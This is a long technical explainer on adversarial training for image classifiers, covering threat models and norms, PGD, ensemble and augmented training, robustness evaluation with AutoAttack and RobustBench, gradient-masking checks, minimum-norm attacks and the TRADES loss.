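# Adversarial training with PGD examples, other models' examples and augmented data: how the variants compare

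## Adversarial training and the three sources of training examples

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool. The developer slightly alters each training input to damage the model's prediction, then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. An input deliberately and slightly altered so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda that an image network first labelled correctly. After the researchers shifted its pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence, though a human viewer sees no difference between the two pictures.

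NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations of vulnerability to adversarial examples back to 2004 for linear spam filters and to 2013 for deep networks. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which other researchers have broken. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising that remain, alongside randomized smoothing (classifying under random noise) and formal verification (proving properties of a model's output). It also notes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires a good deal of extra computation. In work on generative adversarial networks, "adversarial training" instead means training two networks against each other, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) warns readers not to confuse the two uses.

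Adversarial training requires altered inputs, which can come from attacks on the model being trained or on other models. Either kind of attack can start from the original data or from a larger dataset.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can change the model's output by replacing a picture of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

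The attacker usually tries to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but sometimes a particular one (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows, measured in a stated norm. Most of the literature uses one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries, so an ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole change in one pixel or spread it over many. A common ℓ∞ budget for colour images is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

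These budgets are an imperfect substitute for the condition that a person would still see the same thing, which nobody knows how to define formally. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels by a lot but hardly affects what a viewer sees. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) list small rotations and shifts among the natural changes that norm budgets miss, in a set of MIT lecture notes titled *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use ℓ∞ budgets throughout but say that ℓ∞ robustness is not an end in itself.

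Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target model's own parameters and gradients. The gradients used here measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value. NIST's definition is wider and includes knowledge of the training data and any defence the developer has applied. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, called the source or surrogate, and applies them to the target without access to its parameters. This often works because models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. Developers can also use adversarial examples from other models as training data.

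The choice between training variants depends largely on which kind of attacker the defender plans for, and there is some disagreement about that. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box evaluation as the most common in the field, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately, and because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. Tramèr and colleagues agree that white-box security is the stronger notion, but consider black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for a deployed model.

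A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its accuracy was 98.4% on clean inputs and 1% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values between 0 and 1).

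### A linear classifier under three norms

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It has three inputs, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when the score is negative. The input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier answers "yes", which we assume is correct.

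An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.2 wants to push the score below zero. The best way to do that depends on the norm.

| Norm of the budget | Best change to the input | Loss in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 | −0.1 | no (flipped) |
| ℓ2 | about (−0.17, +0.09, −0.04) | 0.2 × 2.29 ≈ 0.46 | about 0.14 | yes |
| ℓ1 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

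The ℓ∞ attacker moves every input by the full 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.5. The ℓ2 attacker moves the input straight against the weight vector, which lowers the score by ε times that vector's Euclidean length. The ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget on the input with the largest weight. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, in general, an attack of size ε in some norm lowers a linear score by ε times the *dual* norm of the weights. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

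At ε = 0.2, the classifier withstands the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on this input but fails against the ℓ∞ attack. Robustness depends on both the norm and the budget, and a budget of 0.2 allows a different amount of change in each norm. The ℓ∞ change in the table has a Euclidean length of about 0.35, and an ℓ2 attack with that budget would lower the score by 0.79 and also flip the answer. This input reaches the decision boundary at ε ≈ 0.17 in ℓ∞, 0.26 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ1. Whether a model is reported as "more robust in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞" therefore depends on the budget chosen for each norm.

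An attacker needs a fairly large ε when a model has only three inputs, but images have thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ attack on a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m moves the score by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 and an average weight of only 0.01, the score moves by about 0.96. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. This explanation for deep networks is a hypothesis, unlike the calculation for linear models.

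### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small on the data as it is. It puts no constraint on what the model does a short distance away from the data, so nobody should be very surprised when the model behaves badly there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the constraint into the training objective:

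min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows, such as all those whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. E is the average over the data.

The inner maximization problem is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds, for each input, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization problem is training, which adjusts the weights to make the average loss at these worst points small. If the worst-case loss gets close to zero, no allowed change fools the model on that data, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee applies only to changes in S, the allowed set.

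For the linear classifier above, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst ℓ∞ change always reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training subtracts that amount from every example's margin before computing the loss. Weights that add too little to the margins to offset this subtraction increase the loss. Suppose training changed the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to (2, 0, 0). The example input would still score 0.6, because the contributions of its second and third entries cancelled out. An ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.2 would now reduce the score by only 0.4, which is too little to change the predicted label. But the classifier would ignore two of its three inputs, and it would lose clean accuracy wherever those inputs carry information about the label.

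Deep networks offer no such formula, so developers alternate between the two problems. For each batch of training data, they run an attack against the current weights, then take an ordinary training step on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues justify this in their lecture notes with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory which states that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. They acknowledge that deep networks do not meet these conditions, because their version of the theorem assumes convexity, but the procedure still works well in practice.

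The main difficulty is the inner problem of finding the perturbed input with the highest loss. An attack finds an input with high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A model trained against a weak attack can reach near-zero training loss and still fail against a stronger attack.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

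x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. On the linear example it produces (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2), the change in the ℓ∞ row of the table, which is the exact worst case for a linear model. For a deep network, FGSM treats the loss as linear across the whole allowed set, which may or may not be accurate. Its advantage is that it needs only one gradient computation per example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each. It usually finds points with higher loss, but it needs a gradient computation for every step.

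Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, which takes little compute, to adversarially train a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The loss gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions. The network's error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. This result provides little evidence about how well the network resists stronger attacks. Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors replace each input with its altered version instead of also training on the clean image.

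### Which model to attack, and which data to start from

The objective leaves open which model the attack runs against during training, and where the data comes from. The variants differ on these points.

| Variant | Model that the examples are computed against | Can the model in training influence them? | Data they start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | The model in training, in its current state | Yes | The original training set |
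| Ensemble adversarial training | Other, fixed models for part of the examples; the model in training for the rest | Not those from the fixed models | The original training set |
| Augmented adversarial training | Either of the above | Depends on the source of the examples | A training set enlarged by image transformations, extra images or generated images |

When the attack runs against the model in training, every update to the weights also changes the next round of examples, so the attack targets new weaknesses as the model fixes old ones. But training can also lower the loss by changing the model so that the attack produces weak examples, and the loss doesn't distinguish this from real resistance to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to prevent this. It uses examples from fixed models, which the model in training cannot weaken. However, these examples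 exploit the fixed models' weaknesses, so they approximate the worst case well only to the extent that the model in training shares those weaknesses.

Augmentation serves a different purpose from PGD examples and other models' examples, and a developer combines it with either source rather than replacing them. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a general algorithm in which each round of training first enlarges or transforms the data and then attacks the result. According to the lecture notes, plain augmentation changes the objective by replacing the maximum over allowed changes with an average over random ones.

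An average is a poor substitute for the maximum. In the linear example, the three inputs can each move up or down by 0.2, which gives eight combinations, and only one of them flips the answer. With thousands of inputs, random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training networks on random noise of the same size as the FGSM changes. The error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, about the same as for the network trained without noise.

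Two of the names are easy to misread. In ensemble adversarial training, several models supply examples during training, but the developer deploys a single model. "Ensemble" ordinarily refers to ensemble learning, in which several models vote or otherwise combine their predictions. "Augmented" is more confusing because the literature uses it in two senses. In the table, augmented adversarial training means giving the attack additional or altered images to start from, and the adversarial examples themselves do not count as the augmentation. However, Tramèr and colleagues write that their method "augments" the training data with adversarial examples, NIST describes all adversarial training in the same terms, and Zhao and colleagues classify the attacks themselves as data enhancement.

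## Deciding which attacks to resist and measuring the result

The attacker that a developer plans for affects the choice of training variant, and also determines which measurements would show that the training worked.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a developer might reveal or keep secret: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness the model uses at test time, and the model's answers. The right attacks for an evaluation depend on which of these the attacker can access.

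| What the attacker can use | Attack to run |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Many-step gradient attacks, plus an attack adapted to the defence |
| The model's scores for every class | Query-based attacks that search by trial and error |
| Only the predicted label | Hard-label attacks, which need many more queries |
| Only public models | Transfer attacks from a similar surrogate |

For a given set of allowed changes, a model that is robust to the white-box attacker in the top row is also robust to all the others, but the reverse doesn't hold. Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. An attacker with only public models has less than this. Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for ensemble adversarial training, so Athalye and colleagues left it out of their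 study of white-box defences.

A developer who expects only transfer attacks still has good reason to measure white-box accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts a secret as part of a defence only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Weights are hard to replace because the developer has to train the model again.

The developer also has to decide which changes to an input count as attacks. In malware detection, an attacker can alter a program as much as they like provided it still does its harm, so a limit on the size of the change, like the pixel budget used for images, would measure the wrong thing. The only error that matters there may be classifying a malicious program as benign. For images, a testable claim could be 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

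### Running the evaluation

The evaluation starts with clean accuracy. If attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may outweigh the benefit of robustness. If a defence refuses to classify suspicious inputs, the developer also needs to know how many ordinary inputs it rejects.

The next step is a strong white-box attack, usually PGD with many steps. The attack is run several times on each image, starting from a new random point in the allowed set each time (these runs are called restarts). The model fails on an image if any run finds an adversarial example. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. The rest of the evaluation is an attempt to lower that limit by finding adversarial examples this attack missed.

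Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as needed for the attack to converge. One check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the attack succeeds on more images, but an evaluator should also vary the step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and the loss tended to level off early, below what a better search could reach.

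AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, removes most of this tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the previous ones failed.

| Component | How it searches | What it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself | Models that look robust because of a poor step size |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Models whose extreme scores flatten the usual loss |
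| Targeted FAB | Search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Some models with masked gradients |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries | Models whose gradients mislead the other three |

The two APGD attacks start with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled. Starting with large steps lets them explore the allowed set before they refine the result with smaller ones.

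AutoAttack needs the second loss because scaling up a classifier's scores can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the class with 10 is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the best wrong class falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero too, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is the negative of the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Here it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and the multiplication doesn't change it.

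Croce and Hein tested two networks by Mądry and colleagues and defences published in 2020 by Pang, Chan, Xiao and their respective co-authors, and the results show the value of running all four attacks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
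|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

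APGD-CE alone would have put the robust accuracy of Pang's model at 89%, when the true figure is zero. FAB alone would not have revealed any weakness in Xiao's model. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, which uses plain PGD adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, and further testing is needed beyond it.

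A transfer test comes next. The surrogate should resemble the target as closely as possible and misclassify the examples with high confidence. The wrong surrogate can make a weak model look strong. For example, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, that examples computed on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones.

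AutoAttack includes a query-based attack, Square Attack, but runs it only once. When Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random restarts on Xiao's model, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. If the deployed model returns only labels, a hard-label attack such as the Boundary Attack matches the threat more closely. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

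Developers should keep at least one type of attack out of training, because a model can adapt to the attack it trained on. The held-out attack has to be of a different kind. The basic iterative method adds little because it is almost the same as PGD without the random start. Better choices are attacks under another norm, small rotations and shifts, or ordinary corruptions such as noise. A model that fails on one of these may still be robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but the failure helps the developer judge how useful that robustness is in practice. Training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited protection under other norms.

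The last test is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, ordinary PGD has no usable gradient. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, against an attack of their own design. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the model but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. They measured 47% for PGD adversarial training without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

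They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference in this way. Seven relied on misleading or missing gradients, and the adapted attacks broke six completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the other two. It adds no component to the finished model for an attacker to work around, so adapting the attack helps less. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks known to the *RobustBench* researchers differed by only 0.03 points. A developer who adds preprocessing, randomness or a detector to an adversarially trained model can't assume that adapted attacks will gain as little.

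### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking can arise by accident, for example from training on single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues describe five signs of it, all of them results that could not occur if the attacks were working properly.

A well-configured many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it could take the same single step and stop. If it does worse, the gradients are leading it to a poor local maximum of the loss.

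Another warning sign is that a transfer or query-based attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows and could run the same attack, so if it does worse, its gradients are probably pointing the wrong way.

Accuracy can also stay above zero at an unlimited budget, which means the attack is failing on some images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, so its accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can't exceed 10%. At 255/255 the attacker can substitute any picture, so a working attack should bring accuracy to zero.

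The remaining two signs follow similar logic. An attack's success rate should rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Random sampling within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, because the gradient attack uses far more information to direct its search.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results for a model without these signs. Its accuracy was 76.31% under one-step PGD and 43.65% under 20-step PGD, both at 8/255, and 59.17% on transferred examples. As the budget rose to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. The random-sampling check is weaker than the others because it used 100 points per image, while Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

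Masking can occur without any of the five signs, though papers often treat their absence as ruling it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the signs, yet fails against an attack that averages gradients over the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found four defences that passed such tests but had overstated robustness for another reason. One term of the attack's loss dominated the others and pulled the search in a poor direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign, a large difference between reasonable one-step attacks.

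AutoAttack has one of these checks built in. It prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The researchers added it because of Xiao's model.

### Union accuracy and average accuracy

Testing a model against several attacks gives one robust accuracy per attack, and these can be combined in more than one way. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly and is then tested on them with three attacks. "Yes" means the model still classifies the image correctly under that attack.

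| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Survives all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes | no | no |
| 9, 10 | no | no | no | no |
| Number surviving | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The average robust accuracy is 60%, the lowest for any one attack is 50%, and the union accuracy is 30%. An attacker who can choose the attack for each image succeeds on seven of the ten, so the union accuracy is the relevant number for security. The average describes an attacker who picks an attack at random without checking whether it worked. The average is also easy to inflate, since adding a fourth attack that fails on every image would raise it to 70% and leave the union accuracy at 30%.

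The separate totals don't determine the union. If 6, 7 and 5 images survive three attacks, the union could be anywhere from 0 to 5 images, depending on how much the survivors overlap. The evaluator therefore has to keep the result for each image. AutoAttack does this for attacks that share one norm and budget, and the same calculation works across norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models when the evaluation covers several norms. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the size of any such gap depends on which attacks are averaged.

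### What the RobustBench leaderboard controls

RobustBench makes published robustness figures more comparable by fixing the test conditions. For ℓ∞ attacks, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For ℓ2 attacks, it is 0.5 on both CIFAR sets. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, and if anyone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure. It excludes models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks can't reliably measure their robustness.

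The benchmark lets entrants choose the architecture, the amount of extra data and the computation they spend on training. The three best CIFAR-10 entries in the 2021 version of the benchmark's paper, since overtaken, had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The first and third came from the same paper, but the first used extra real images and a network of depth 70, while the third used generated images and a network of depth 106. A developer therefore can't tell from the two-point difference whether real images are better than generated ones.

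Most pairs of leaderboard entries differ in more than one training choice. Croce and colleagues note that the best models were still variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Readers can see which entries used extra data and can search by architecture, which helps somewhat. To isolate the effect of one choice, a developer has to train two models that differ only in that choice and attack both in the same way.

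*VanillaBench* (2026) notes that RobustBench, still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, lists no ordinarily trained models for reference. RobustBench therefore shows a robust model's clean accuracy, but not how much robust training reduced it.

### Measuring the smallest successful change

AutoAttack looks for an adversarial example within one chosen budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which was about 0.17 in ℓ∞ for the linear classifier's example input in the previous section. Robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of test images for which the smallest such change is larger than ε, so one set of attacks on the test images gives the accuracy at every budget.

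The curve matters because the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Suppose the smallest changes that make model A misclassify four images are 9, 9, 10 and 10 steps of 1/255, and the smallest for model B are 5, 7, 14 and 16. At a budget of 8/255, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At 12/255, A has 0% and B still has 50%. A leaderboard that used only the 8/255 budget would not show this reversal.

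Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, checked how often this happens by running AutoAttack on 30 published models at a range of budgets and recording the rankings. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of the movement could be noise, since they tested each model on 1,000 images and a handful of images can change the order of models with similar scores. Under ℓ∞, only one pair changed order beyond the standard budget, so these changes matter less to a developer worried about somewhat larger ℓ∞ attacks.

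Their main contribution is a way to combine minimum-norm attacks under a limit on computation. No single attack finds the smallest change for every image, so they started with a pool of seven and kept the smallest distance any of them found. A greedy procedure then divided a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model) among the attacks, adding queries where they improved the estimate most. They tuned the division on 17 models and tested it on the other 13, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

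Over the full curve, the 12,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. At the single budget AutoAttack normally uses, the new method matched or beat it on all 13 models in ℓ2 but on only 5 in ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore remains the better choice for testing a claim about ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255. It also often uses fewer queries, because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. On the 13 test models in ℓ∞, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries.

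The staged budgets help discard weak candidates early. Extra queries can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its 4,000-query curve already lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the new model is worse, because the established model's curve is also only an upper limit and a stronger attack might lower it further.

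To rank models without choosing a budget, they compute the area under each model's curve and divide it by the area for an imaginary best model, one that matches the most robust model in the pool on every image. This score depends on which models are in the pool, and it doesn't show whether a model is strong against small or large changes. A more serious limitation is that the attack pool contains only white-box gradient attacks. Masked gradients can make all of them fail at once, so an evaluator still has to run the transfer and query-based tests.

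## Training on PGD examples

PGD adversarial training puts an attack inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of images, the training code goes through these steps:

1. Add a random change to each image, drawn from the allowed set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
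4. Return any value that has left the allowed set to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights once.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which x′ is the current altered image:

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y)) )

If a pixel has the value 100, the budget is ε = 8 and the step is α = 2, all in units of 1/255, the pixel may take any value from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive. The pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there as long as the gradient stays positive, and drops to 106 if the sign flips. The projection also keeps pixels within the limits of the image format, so a pixel that began at 252 can't rise above 255. The general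 formula in the survey by Zhao and colleagues includes this limit explicitly.

The sign of a pixel's gradient can flip because the gradient depends on the values of the other pixels, which all change at the same time. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it can't adjust for the change.

After the weight update, the code discards the altered images. In the next epoch (full pass through the training data), it attacks the original images again, from new random starts and against the updated weights.

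### Choosing the settings

The number of steps K and the step size α have to suit each other. A very small α wastes the steps, and an α close to ε makes the attack jump between the edges of the allowed set. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget ε of 8/255. Seven steps move a pixel by at most 14/255, but the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other. Ten steps of the same size can cross the whole range. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer addition to adversarial training, used ten steps.

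More steps make a stronger attack, but going far beyond 20 usually adds little. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On a later network by other researchers, 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points more than 20 steps did. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with many steps takes a lot of compute, and most developers use them only for evaluation.

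Developers usually set the training budget ε to the budget in the threat model. Training at one budget also protects against attacks with smaller budgets. The networks trained by Mądry and colleagues were at least as accurate against these weaker attacks as at the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3. A developer who is unsure about the attacker's budget might therefore want to train at a larger one, but a larger ε makes the task harder for the network to learn and worsens the late decline in robust accuracy described below.

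Restarts are useful for evaluation but not for training. On the MNIST network, a single 40-step run left accuracy at 93.2%, and keeping the worst result of 20 runs lowered it to 90.4%. In training, each image gets a new random start every epoch anyway, so Mądry and colleagues saw no reason to use several starts per batch.

Model size matters more in PGD training than in ordinary training. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training points of different classes, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each point from the boxes of other classes, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a network that had only two and four filters in its convolutional layers and repeatedly doubling its size. The small networks could learn the digits well in ordinary training, but under PGD training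 they gave every image the same label. If this happens, a larger network is worth trying before looking for a bug in the attack.

The effect also appears in larger networks. Jin and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the same loss. The larger one, a WideResNet, had 52.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.6% for the smaller ResNet-18. Its clean accuracy was only about one point higher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the wider literature and treats the need for large networks as an obstacle to practical use, since many developers can't deploy a very large model. One response is to train a large robust network, then train a small one to imitate it.

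### The TRADES loss

The plain loss looks only at the altered image. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses one term for the clean image and another for how much the attack changes the prediction:

Plain: max over x′ of L(f(x′), y)

TRADES: L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the model's class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets how much a change in the prediction counts compared with an error on the clean image.

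TRADES is based on splitting the robust error into two parts, one from clean images the model misclassifies and the other from clean images it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call the second part the boundary error. They illustrate the conflict between the two parts with points on a line whose correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors on these points, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. On this problem, TRADES approaches the perfect classifier as β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

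To see how β affects training on a single image, suppose there are two classes and two models. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Model B gives it 0.6 on both.

| Model | Plain loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (confident but less stable) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B (unsure but stable) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

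The plain loss is the same for both models because it doesn't include the clean image. The TRADES loss is lower for A at β = 1 and lower for B at β = 6.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with a range of weights and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
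| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
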